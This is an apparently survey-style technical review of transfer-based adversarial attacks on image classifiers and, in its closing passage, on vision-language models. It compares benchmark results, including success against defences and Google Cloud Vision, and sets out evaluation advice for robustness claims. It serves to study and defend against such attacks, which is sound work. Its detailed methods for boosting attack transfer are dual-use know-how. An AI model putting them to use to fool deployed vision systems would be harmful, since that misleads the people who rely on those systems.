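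*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that the methods all improve transfer in the same way, by weakening the interactions between perturbations in different regions of an image. An interaction is the combined effect of two perturbations beyond the sum of their separate effects. But the derivation for RAP leaves out the sign and clipping operations, and a sign step can turn a tiny difference between gradients into a large one. Also, IR, an attack that reduces interactions directly, scores about the same as momentum alone in the 2026 benchmark.

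Gradient alignment explains the most, but the techniques seem to improve it in different ways. Momentum probably helps because early gradients limit the drift away from the victim's gradients. Averaging over noise probably helps by removing fluctuations peculiar to the surrogate, and Wu and colleagues measured the resulting improvement in alignment directly. Flatness would also explain why noise helps, since the average loss over a neighbourhood is high only if most of the neighbours have a high loss. The success of noise averaging is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

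The training analogy is a better guide to image transformations than flatness is. Shuffling blocks or resizing can move an image far outside the small neighbourhoods in which researchers define flatness. Yun and colleagues also found useful transformations by searching among the tools used to train models.

Feature-level attacks fit the alignment account when they keep the attack tied to the original image's features, as ILA and NAA approximately do. None of the three explanations gives a clear reason to attack several layers. In He and colleagues' test of FMAA, attacking several layers did no better than attacking the best single layer, although the training analogy might suggest that extra layers act like extra data.

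For feature blending, the evidence for alignment comes from ILPD. But Clean Feature Mixup kept most of its benefit when the features it took from other images were adversarial rather than benign, so it seems to work more like augmentation than a correction for drift.

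## How much of each gain survives when the techniques are combined and compared fairly?

Most papers measure a technique by adding it to I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, which can overstate its value to an attacker who already uses other techniques. For example, if two techniques both remove gradient noise, the second may add little to an attack that already includes the first. The new attack may also compute twenty times as many gradients as the baseline it outperforms.

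Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark called TA-Bench to deal with both problems. It tests combinations of techniques but does not cover ILPD, which the same group designed, or recent transformations such as OPS. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues leaves out combinations of techniques from different categories.

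### A search for the best combination

TA-Bench uses ten ImageNet models: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer. Each serves in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. Li and colleagues chose 5,000 images that all ten models classified correctly, and ran every attack for 100 steps with ε = 8/255, half the usual limit. They report the victims' accuracy on the attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and 90% accuracy corresponds to a 10% success rate.

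The search covered several forms of momentum, as well as DI's resizing, TI's shifting, SI's scaling, Admix, random noise and patch dropping, which randomly removes half of the perturbation's patches at each step. For TI, the researchers shifted the image by up to three pixels because this worked better than blurring the gradient. Every attack computed one gradient per step, at a single altered copy of the image. PI-FGSM in the table is a momentum variant that looks ahead along the previous gradient.

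| Attack | Average accuracy of the victims (%) |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.58 |
| I-FGSM with noise | 89.32 |
| I-FGSM with scaling | 88.26 |
| MI-FGSM | 87.64 |
| Noise, patch dropping, DI and TI, with MI-FGSM | 42.46 |
| The same four alterations with NI-FGSM | 42.45 |
| The same four alterations with PI-FGSM | 42.42 |

The best combination raised the average success rate from 8.42% with I-FGSM to 57.58%, without computing extra gradients. I-FGSM is a weak baseline at 100 steps because its examples transfer worse after too many steps, but MI-FGSM also ran for 100 steps and was still 45 points behind the combination.

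Adding more alterations usually helped, but adding scaling to the best combination weakened it, raising the victim models' accuracy to 43.12% (43.28% in the detailed results), and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that combining patch dropping with scaling or Admix changes the image too much. They used each method's default settings, so milder versions might have helped.

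The average also hides large differences between surrogates. Scaling raised the victims' accuracy from 35.70% to 42.92% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 52.98% to 44.00% with EfficientNetV2-M, another convolutional network. No single combination was best for every surrogate.

### What momentum still adds

In the strong attack, the three momentum variants performed within 0.04 points of each other. Gains of one or two points over MI-FGSM, such as those Tao and colleagues measured for AdaMI, may therefore disappear in a stronger attack. However, Tao and colleagues' own results suggest otherwise, because they report that adding AdaMI's scaling to NCS, the attack now called MEF, made it transfer better than any other optimisation-based attack.

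Using some form of momentum helped, lowering the victims' accuracy by 3.9 points on its own. The ten best combinations all included momentum, and the weakest of them scored 43.37%. Without momentum, the four alterations must have scored worse than that, so momentum contributed at least 0.9 points.

Li and colleagues repeated the search, limiting the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each pixel. Momentum alone then made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 92.34%, compared with 92.31% for the plain attack. Adding momentum to the four alterations lowered accuracy from 56.09% to 55.76%, and the best momentum variant lowered it to 55.61%.

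This result bears on the suggestion that momentum helps by making the perturbation larger. The limit was 5 and each attack took 100 steps of size 1, so even a zigzagging attack had plenty of steps to reach the limit. If the final perturbations were about equally long, momentum's steadier direction did not help by itself. However, Li and colleagues do not report the final lengths, and Dong and colleagues had found a large gain from momentum under a similar limit.

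### Averaging as a control

Some attacks average gradients over many altered copies of the input, but their papers credit a more specific mechanism, such as the correction term in variance tuning or the weaker interactions in IR. Another of these attacks, TAIG, follows the direction of a path attribution computed for pixels instead of intermediate features.

Li and colleagues compared each of these attacks with a control that computed the same number of gradients per step and averaged them. The control for variance tuning used noisy copies of the input, the one for IR used copies with dropped patches, and the one for TAIG used copies with both scaling and noise. All three controls reduced the victim models' average accuracy more than the corresponding attacks did, and they also did so under the limit on the perturbation's total length.

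Averaging therefore seems to account for most of these attacks' success. This is unsurprising for variance tuning, which is already close to plain averaging over neighbours. Something similar may happen in TAIG, where a path attribution multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. If the baseline is black, that difference is never negative, so multiplying by it cannot change the sign of any entry, and a sign step would depend only on the average over darkened copies. For IR, the result is further evidence against the theory that transfer attacks work by weakening interactions.

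The test does not show that every refinement of averaging is useless. GRA might keep its lead over variance tuning in such a test, but the control would have to use plain averaging over GRA's wider noise range.

A control with equal computation can still be too weak. Liu and Wang tested LI-Boost, which aims to make a perturbation less sensitive to its exact position, against MI-FGSM. LI-Boost computed 30 gradients in each of ten steps, and MI-FGSM ran for 300 steps, so both used 300 gradients. The extra steps barely helped MI-FGSM and sometimes hurt it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for example, its success rate on Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%. Liu and Wang concluded that LI-Boost's gains come from its objective and not from the extra computation. But additional steps are a poor use of gradients, and averaging over 30 noisy or shifted copies in each of ten steps would have been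 a stronger control.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can also need different amounts of computation. Zheng and colleagues count the gradients for attacks that use five surrogates together. Over 100 steps, MI-FGSM computes 500 gradients, the ensemble attack CWA 1,000 and RAP 3,000. For input transformations, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* fixes the number of copies per step and reports running time and memory separately, because transformations that need the same number of gradients can still differ in both.

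### Inner-layer attacks on a stronger base

Li and colleagues also added feature-level attacks to I-FGSM and to their best combination. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy. The last two columns show the results of retesting the best combination with 15 new victim models and with ε = 16/255.

| Feature-level attack | On I-FGSM (%) | On the strong combination (%) | Strong, new victims (%) | Strong, ε = 16/255 (%) |
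|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.58 | 42.42 | 52.65 | 22.73 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 | 53.48 | 22.93 |
| ILA++ | 79.85 | 41.50 | 52.96 | 18.54 |
| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 | 62.92 | 36.55 |
| TAP | 91.25 | 51.54 | 62.13 | 25.85 |

NAA improves on I-FGSM by 19 points but brings no gain when added to the strong combination. ILA++ improves on I-FGSM by 12 points but adds less than one point to the combination. FIA improves on I-FGSM by almost 12 points but makes the combination 12 points worse. TAP, which disturbs every layer, barely improves on I-FGSM and makes the combination nine points worse.

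The main test favored the feature-level attacks. Li and colleagues chose the layer for each surrogate using 500 separate images, but they measured success on the same nine victims that they later used for the results. On the 15 new victims, ILA++ no longer had a lead, and the original ILA scored 52.65%, the same as the combination without a feature-level attack.

The strong combination could still be improved. Adding SGM, which sends more of the gradient through a network's skip connections, lowered the victims' accuracy from 52.98% to 27.82% with EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate. A plausible reason the feature-level attacks added little is that the combination already provides much of what they offer. FIA and NAA average gradients over altered copies of the image when they choose their feature weights, and the combination already varies the image at every step.

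The best layer for ILA was closer to the output when ILA was added to the strong combination than when it was added to I-FGSM. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it moved from the fourth of twelve blocks to the twelfth, and with ResNet-50 it moved from the second group of layers to the fourth. Features this close to the output behave much more like class scores, so the best inner-layer attack was more like an ordinary attack on the output.

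The results are more favourable overall at the larger, customary perturbation limit of ε = 16/255. ILA lowered the victims' accuracy by five points, from 22.73% to 17.69%, and ILA++ lowered it by four. Feature-level attacks can therefore still improve a strong attack at this limit, but the benefit depends on the method, and FIA did even worse here.

### Combining transformations in sequence or side by side

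TA-Bench applies its augmentations one after another to the same copy of the input. Yun and colleagues mostly applied each augmentation to its own copies and averaged all the gradients. The number of copies then grows much more slowly than if the attack ran every version of one augmentation through every version of the next. With five augmentations and three versions of each, the first approach needs 15 copies and the second needs 3⁵ = 243.

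Side-by-side copies also stay recognisable. When Yun and colleagues applied their best set of augmentations in sequence, the surrogate correctly classified only 21.0% of the copies, compared with 82.4% of side-by-side copies. Average attack success was 26.1% in sequence and 88.9% side by side. Short sequences can still work well, since L2T improved with up to four operations per copy.

To test whether more augmentations are always better, Yun and colleagues tried all 128 combinations of seven options, one of which was DI, TI and SI together. Adding an option nearly always preserved or improved transfer. Only sharpening and a neural network that repaints the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait sometimes reduced it. They then used a genetic search over all their augmentations to select a set of 33.

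Yun and colleagues also reran the TA-Bench combination. The table gives average success on normally trained victim models. The number of gradients is the number of copies per step times the number of steps.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Seconds per image | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI, TI and SI | 50 | 0.72 | 82.1 |
| DI, TI and SI, plus greyscale copies | 100 | 1.10 | 86.2 |
| TA-Bench combination | 100 | 1.65 | 85.0 |
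| Admix, DI and TI | 150 | 1.68 | 79.7 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | 300 | 3.62 | 89.6 |
| DI, TI and SI, plus variance tuning | 1,050 | 11.29 | 82.9 |
| Set of 33 from the genetic search | 1,650 | 40.27 | 92.6 |

Adding variance tuning to DI, TI and SI gains less than one point, although it needs 21 times as many gradients. Adding greyscale copies gains four points with twice as many gradients. Sampling with noise, as variance tuning does, therefore helps little against undefended models once an attack uses varied transformations, although variance tuning helped more against adversarially trained models.

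The larger sets seem to lead because their copies are more varied, not because there are more of them. Yun and colleagues found that giving the older attacks more copies barely improved them. When they sampled only 30 of the 165 copies that the set of 33 produces at each step, the attack ran seven times faster and transferred about equally well.

The genetic search calls for caution because it chose augmentations by their success on models that also served as victims in the main results. The search did not use Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. With four surrogates attacked together, the set of 33 succeeded against that service on 82.1% of images, the TA-Bench combination on 81.3%, and the best of the 128 combinations on 76.5%.

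*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) also reports gains from adding a new transformation, FSA, to existing ones. FSA augments the image's high frequencies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding it to single transformations improved average success by 18.5% to 49.2%, including 41.5% for BSR. When the base already combined SI, DI and TI, the improvement ranged from 7.8% to 39.1%. A new transformation can apparently still help a strong base, though the smallest gains came when the base already combined several transformations.

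### Feature blending and strong input averaging

None of these tests combines feature blending with a strong set of input transformations. The closest evidence is in the ILPD paper, where ILPD and DI together did better than either alone, but DI alone is far weaker than the TA-Bench combination.

ILPD's gain may partly overlap with that of the TA-Bench combination, since both include noise and FAUG's feature noise added little to variance tuning. But ILPD also keeps the gradients close to the original image's features, which random transformations do not, and Clean Feature Mixup gained more with resizing than without it. Adding ILPD to the TA-Bench combination, with ILPD's own noise switched off, would show how much of ILPD's 35-point lead over momentum survives.

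### Other ways to get a misleading result

A weak baseline can make almost any technique look good. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used I-FGSM as the baseline for ten attacks and treated a better result as a sign of a more effective attack. But choosing a better number of steps can alone improve I-FGSM by 15 points, so beating its default version is weak evidence that an attack is more effective.

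In the 2026 benchmark, ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after variance tuning have a lower average success rate than it does. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Some of the lower scores are easier to justify because the attacks need less computation. GI-FGSM, for example, computes far fewer gradients than variance tuning. The lower scores among input transformations are harder to justify, since seven of the 15 listed after DEM score below it even though DEM is one of the attacks that need less computation.

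The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of technique. With the same TA-Bench combination, the victims' average accuracy was 58.62% when the surrogate was Inception v3, a standard choice in older papers, and 32.74% when it was ViT-B. This 26-point difference is larger than the average gain of any feature-level attack over I-FGSM. The surrogate also affects how the techniques rank. On I-FGSM, FIA beat NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19, but NAA won with the other eight surrogates.

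Two models with the same architecture can also behave differently if their training differed. ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture, but when Li and colleagues added SE, an attack that treats a transformer's blocks as an ensemble, the victims' accuracy was 35.93% with ViT-B as the surrogate and 18.61% with DeiT-B. Wang and colleagues recommend the latest ResNet weights from torchvision, a widely used library, because stronger data augmentation during training has made these versions more robust. Attack success on the older weights may overstate the threat to a current model.

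Many papers also skip the preprocessing that a real image would go through. A deployed ResNet-50 typically resizes an image to 256 by 256 pixels and crops the centre to 224 by 224. When Li and colleagues included each victim model's normal preprocessing, the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Skipping preprocessing therefore made the attack look slightly stronger than it was.

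Wang and colleagues add that researchers often test adversarial examples as decimal numbers, while an attacker has to save them as image files. An ordinary PNG file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding removes a change of 0.3 to a pixel value, and JPEG compression discards more detail. Rounding should have little effect on MI-FGSM, which moves each value by 1.6 per step in the benchmark. It could have more effect on attacks that drop the sign function and change some values by tiny amounts.

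### The gains compared

The table gives gains in success rate, in percentage points, against undefended victims. The figures come from TA-Bench unless noted otherwise, and a negative figure means the technique made the attack weaker. The rows use different base attacks and victims, so the gains are only roughly comparable between rows.

| Technique | Gain on a simple attack | Gain on a stronger attack | Extra cost | Strength of the evidence |
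|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3.9 over I-FGSM | at least 0.9 | almost none | strong for simple attacks, but the gain depends on the number of steps |
| Averaging over noise | 2.3 with one noisy copy per step; 20 for variance tuning over momentum in the 2026 benchmark | 0.8 for variance tuning on DI, TI and SI (Yun and colleagues) | one gradient per copy | strong for averaging itself, weak for added corrections |
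| Image transformations | 17 for DI over momentum in the 2026 benchmark | 45 for noise, patch dropping, DI and TI together over momentum | none with one copy per step | strong, from several independent tests |
| Attacking one inner layer | 12 to 19 for ILA++, FIA and NAA | −12 to +0.9; +5 for ILA at ε = 16/255 | choosing a layer, plus a second stage or feature weights | strong for simple attacks, mixed for strong ones |
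| Attacking every layer | 0.3 for TAP | −9 for TAP | extra terms in the loss | weak, since TAP also smooths the perturbation |
| Feature blending | 35 for ILPD over momentum in the 2026 benchmark, partly from noise | 16 for ILPD on DI, in its designers' tests | almost none | good for ILPD alone, thin for combinations |

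## Do the techniques work for targeted attacks and against defended models?

Most of the gains described so far come from untargeted attacks on undefended models, the easiest conditions for an attacker. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet model succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), this amounts to a targeted attack on whichever class is easiest to reach.

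### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

A transferred perturbation can raise the score of the attacker's target class more than any other and still fail as a targeted attack. Suppose a victim model scores an image at 10 for the true class, 6 for a similar class and 2 for the target class, and the perturbation changes these scores to 6, 7 and 6.5. The model now predicts the similar class, so the attack succeeds only if any wrong answer counts, as in an untargeted attack.

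The boundaries between classes also differ from network to network. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image crosses any boundary around its true class, but a targeted attack has to move the image into the chosen class's region, which may overlap little between the surrogate and the victim. Targeted perturbations can therefore be very specific to the networks used to make them. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran a plain targeted attack on four convolutional networks together. It produced the chosen class at least 98.9% of the time on three of them, but less than 1% of the time on each of the four vision transformers. The untargeted version fooled those transformers on 32% to 68% of images.

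*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason why targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Different models tend to use the same part of an image to recognise the object that is really there, so an untargeted attack that disrupts this part affects them all. The parts they use to detect an object that isn't there vary from model to model. A targeted attack may therefore put the features of a marmoset in one corner of the image when the victim model's marmoset prediction depends on another.

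### The loss and the number of steps

The cross-entropy loss adds a difficulty of its own. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident of the chosen class. *S⁴ST* (2024) gives the gradient for the features φ just before the last layer, where t is the chosen class and wᵢ and pᵢ are the weight vector and probability of class i:

∂L/∂φ = (pₜ − 1) · wₜ + Σ pᵢ · wᵢ, summed over all classes except t.

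The other probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ, so both parts fade together. At pₜ = 0.99, the factor is 0.01.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −zₜ, where zₜ is the surrogate's score for the chosen class. The gradient of this loss with respect to zₜ is always −1, which they argue lets the attack keep improving after the surrogate already gives the chosen class a high probability. Gradient size can't be the whole explanation, because the sign function discards it and standard MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its norm. Size does matter if the running sum adds raw gradients, as in the published algorithm for Zeng and colleagues' attack, because cross-entropy's small late gradients then barely change the sum. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of the surrogate's strongest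 rival classes, which may not be the victim's, while the logit loss only raises the chosen class's score.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that under cross-entropy loss, the gap between the target class's score and the other scores soon stops growing. A wider gap should help the example cross another model's decision boundary. One remedy is to divide all the scores by a constant before computing the loss. This increases the factor 1 − pₜ in the gradient, where pₜ is the target class's probability. With a single rival class and a gap of 10, dividing the scores by 5 raises this factor from about 0.00005 to 0.12.

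Targeted attacks also need far more steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson combined momentum, TI's blurring and DI's resizing, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. The table gives the targeted success rates.

| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Inception v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
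| Logit | 20 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | 100 | 63.3 | 55.7 | 7.2 |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss's lead grows from 2 points after 20 steps to 30 points after 300. Because a comparison at 20 steps would miss most of this lead, the 2026 benchmark runs targeted attacks for 300 steps and untargeted ones for 10.

Zhao, Liu and Larson found that resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or blurring alone made little difference. They reason that momentum can steady an attack's direction but can't aim it more accurately at a class. Resizing gives the surrogate a different view of the image at each step, which probably also explains why hundreds of steps help here, even though they often hurt plain I-FGSM.

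Success also depends on which class is the target. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% when the target was the class ranked second for the original image to 25.1% when it was the class ranked last. With the logit loss, it started lower, at 83.8%, but fell only to 52.8%. On Google Cloud Vision, examples made with the logit loss on four surrogates removed the correct label from the results for 51 of 100 images, but added the chosen label for only 18.

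### Two designs for targeted attacks

Object-based diverse input (ODI) extends the idea of resizing. At each step, it pastes the adversarial image onto a randomly chosen 3D object, renders the object from a random viewpoint under random lighting, and adds a noisy background. The attack computes its gradient on the rendered picture, so the pattern for the target class has to work under changes in curvature, perspective and shading as well as size.

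The Everywhere attack deals with the mismatch in where models look. It tries to plant the chosen class in many parts of the image, so that at least one falls where the victim is looking. Each step works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a four-by-four grid and pick nine of the sixteen blocks at random.
2. Place each block alone, in its original position, on a canvas filled with the dataset's average colour.
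3. Run the targeted attack on these nine partial images and the full image together, with the same target for all ten.

Zeng and colleagues checked the explanation on 200 images with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They measured what share of the image region the victim used to recognise the chosen class was also in the region the surrogate used. For ResNet-50 as the victim, the share rose from 0.38 with a plain attack to 0.65 with Everywhere, and for Inception v3 it rose from 0.25 to 0.50. This confirms that the attack spreads its target over more of the image, but it's weaker evidence that the spread causes the transfer, since any attack that enlarged the surrogate's region would tend to score higher.

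With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 200 steps, Everywhere raised the logit attack's average success over four victims from 38.6% to 49.7%. With Inception v3, the average rose from 2.1% to 8.4%. Everywhere also raised Clean Feature Mixup's success by nine points on ResNet-50. However, Everywhere processes ten images per step and the attacks it improves on process one, so a fair control would average over ten resized copies of the whole image.

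The benchmark lets us compare these two designs with transformations made for untargeted attacks. The last two columns exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Attack | Original purpose | Published targeted average (%) | Targeted, seven undefended victims (%) | Untargeted, same victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | targeted | 21.9 | 21.9 | not tested |
| BSR | untargeted | 23.6 | 27.0 | 84.5 |
| OPS | untargeted | 37.7 | 23.7 | 96.5 |
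| Everywhere | targeted | 41.3 | 54.0 | not tested |
| L2T | untargeted | 56.6 | 77.6 | 85.5 |

Wang and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks, Everywhere in particular, generally do better. L2T, which learns its mix of transformations during the attack, beats Everywhere by almost 24 points on the undefended victims, and BSR beats ODI.

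An attack's untargeted score is also a poor guide to its targeted score. BSR and L2T are within a point of each other on untargeted attacks but 51 points apart on targeted ones. OPS has the best untargeted score, and its published targeted average is higher than BSR's, but it falls behind BSR without its results on defended models, which are hard to believe.

### Five defended victims

Besides adversarial training and randomised smoothing, the benchmark includes three defences that try to remove the perturbation. HGD is a denoising network trained to restore the features that the classifier would have computed on the original image. NRP is a purifier network trained to undo perturbations that distort a model's features. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

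The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | What counts as success | Adversarial training (%) | Randomised smoothing (%) | HGD (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | any wrong class | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | any wrong class | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| MEF | any wrong class | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
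| OPS | any wrong class | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Everywhere | the chosen class | 0.2 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| L2T | the chosen class | 0.2 | 0.0 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| OPS | the chosen class | 45.2 | 36.3 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 39.1 |

HGD gives almost no protection against the stronger attacks. MEF, which averages over conditionally sampled neighbours, fools HGD exactly as often as it fools the undefended victim models on average. In targeted attacks, L2T makes HGD predict the chosen class more often than it makes those models do so.

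The other four defences stop nearly every targeted attack except OPS. OPS is reported to produce the chosen class on the adversarially trained model 45.2% of the time, about twice its average on models with no defence, while L2T does so 0.2% of the time. OPS's figures on these defences most likely count every wrong answer, not just the chosen class, because they are close to what a moderately strong untargeted attack scores on the same defences. Without these figures, OPS's results as a targeted attack would be unremarkable.

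### How many of the errors did the attack cause?

On the adversarially trained victim, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score within one point of each other, which again suggests errors that neither attack caused. Wang and colleagues don't report the victim's error rate on unaltered images, but their tables allow an estimate. The weakest attack on this victim, a generator called ADA, scores 38.4%, and many other weak attacks score between 39% and 40%. Attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes, so the victim probably misclassifies about 38% of the unaltered images. That rate is normal for this kind of model. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) misclassified 39.4% of unaltered ImageNet images.

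The table takes 38.4% as the victim's error without an attack and assumes that images it already got wrong stay wrong.

| Attack | Reported success (%) | Caused by the attack (points) | Share of correctly classified images that the attack changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 9.2 | 15 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 22.5 | 37 |

The real gap between attacks is much wider than the reported one. In the reported figures, OPS is about one and a half times as effective as I-FGSM, but after subtracting the estimated clean error, it causes roughly seventeen times as many errors. This ratio is sensitive to the estimate, since a clean error one point lower would nearly double the errors attributed to I-FGSM.

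Randomised smoothing probably has a similar floor, near 26%. The targeted results don't have this problem, because ordinary mistakes rarely match the class the attacker chose.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, test only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly, so errors on clean images don't count as successful attacks. They also argue that ε = 16/255 makes untargeted transfer look too easy, because a perturbation that large may simply spoil the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three newer undefended models as victims, lowering ε from 16/255 to 4/255 cut the average success rate of OPS from 71.9% to 14.3% and that of MEF from 49.4% to 8.6%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, none of the seven attacks they tried at 4/255 succeeded on more than 2.2% of images.

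### Robust models as surrogates

These low rates all come from ordinary surrogates. An attacker can also download an adversarially trained model and compute the perturbation on that, an approach Awad and colleagues tested.

They adversarially trained 36 architectures, with perturbations of up to 2 on the 0–255 scale, and compared them with standard versions. The transfer test used four small networks as surrogates and eight large ones as victims, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 with MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The averages for unaltered images come from their results for each victim.

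| Images | Standard victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Attacked from standard surrogates | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Attacked from adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates have an advantage of six points against standard victims and do better in 27 of the 32 pairings. Most of the exceptions involve networks of the same or a closely related design, such as a small and a large DenseNet. Against adversarially trained victims, the advantage is 35 points and appears in every pairing. Adversarially training the victim therefore blocks most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed from a standard surrogate, but it doesn't reduce the success rate of attacks from an adversarially trained one.

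Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on the shapes and parts of objects, which other networks also use, and less on textures peculiar to one network. Their heatmaps for a few images fit this account. Because publishing a robust model can make other models easier to attack, they conclude that developers should test both how well a robust model resists attack and how well attacks made on it transfer to other models.

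The size of the perturbation limits what we can conclude from this result. The victim models had trained against changes of up to 2 but faced changes of up to 16, which nobody would expect them to withstand. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between four adversarially trained models at ε = 4/255. PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random starting point, succeeded on only 5.8% of images on average. OPS succeeded on 5.9%, so its many transformations made almost no difference.

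At ε = 16/255 their results agree with Awad and colleagues'. Plain PGD run on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three undefended victims on an average of 6.2% of images. Run on an adversarially trained Swin transformer, the same attack fooled four undefended victims on 78.5%, more than OPS achieved from the ordinary ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that large perturbations damage images in general. But the PGD perturbations from the ResNet-50 had the same size limit and did little harm, so the pattern must matter as well as the size. Testing random noise at the same ε would show how much of the effect is due to size alone.

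Targeted attacks transfer better when the surrogate is even very slightly robust. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against tiny perturbations raised the logit attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 46.0% on the same four victims. The highest score on the benchmark's adversarially trained victim, 70.8%, comes from DRA, which also changes the surrogate, fine-tuning it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images.

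Adversarial examples can also transfer between purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put a fast diffusion purifier in front of a ResNet-50, ran PGD through both, and averaged each gradient over five random runs of the purifier. At ε = 4/255, the examples succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images against other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The surrogate and victim systems used the same ResNet-50, so the purifier was the only part the attacker didn't know. The success rate would probably be lower if the classifier were also unknown.

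### What a robustness claim should survive

Targeted attacks from an ordinary surrogate almost never produce the attacker's chosen class on four of the five defended models. The defences give much less protection when any mistake is harmful, and success rates from one standard surrogate are weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do.

A developer who claims that a model is robust to transferred attacks should first measure its accuracy on unaltered images, then count only the errors that the attack adds. The tests should include strong input transformations like those in OPS, which fools an adversarially trained model far more often than MI-FGSM, an attack that barely affects it. At least one surrogate should have the same kind of defence as the victim. Targeted tests need hundreds of steps and should include some low-ranked target classes. The developer should also report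 results both at the perturbation size the defence was built for and at larger ones, because a model can resist attacks at 4/255 but fail badly at 16/255.

Passing all of these wouldn't show that the model is robust to an attacker who obtains its weights. At ε = 4/255, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Wang, Zheng and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.2% of images, while PGD using the adversarially trained model's own gradients fooled it on 32.2%.

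## Do the techniques carry over to vision-language models?

Vision-language models process images and text together. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption close together. ALBEF and TCL add a third network that combines image and text features to predict whether they match. Large vision-language models such as LLaVA pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer.

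The attacker usually computes gradients on an encoder, which takes much less compute than using a whole large model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) that such an attack has to transfer twice. The perturbation has to change the output of the victim's image encoder, and that change has to get through the language model and alter the answer.

### A distance instead of a class loss

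Without a list of classes, the attacker needs a different loss. A common choice is the negative cosine similarity between the embeddings of the picture x′ and its caption t:

L(x′, t) = −cos(f_I(x′), f_T(t)),

where f_I and f_T are the two encoders. An untargeted attack raises this loss, which pushes picture and caption apart. A targeted attack moves the picture's embedding towards that of a description the attacker chose. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so all four techniques can be applied to it.

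The new loss has a steadier gradient with respect to the model's output than cross-entropy does. The gradient's length is sin θ / ‖v‖, where v is the image embedding and θ is the angle between the two embeddings. As cos θ falls from 0.5 to −0.1, sin θ rises only from 0.87 to just under 1, whereas the corresponding factor in cross-entropy can grow fiftyfold during an attack.

In retrieval tests, the victim model ranks captions for a picture or pictures for a caption. An attack succeeds if a correct match loses first place or, on a stricter measure, drops out of the top ten. A perturbation can lower the correct match's score without changing the ranking. For example, if a picture scores 0.6 with its own caption and 0.4 with the closest rival, halving both scores leaves its own caption in first place. In other tests, the model generates captions that are compared with human ones, or judges whether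 a given caption fits the picture.

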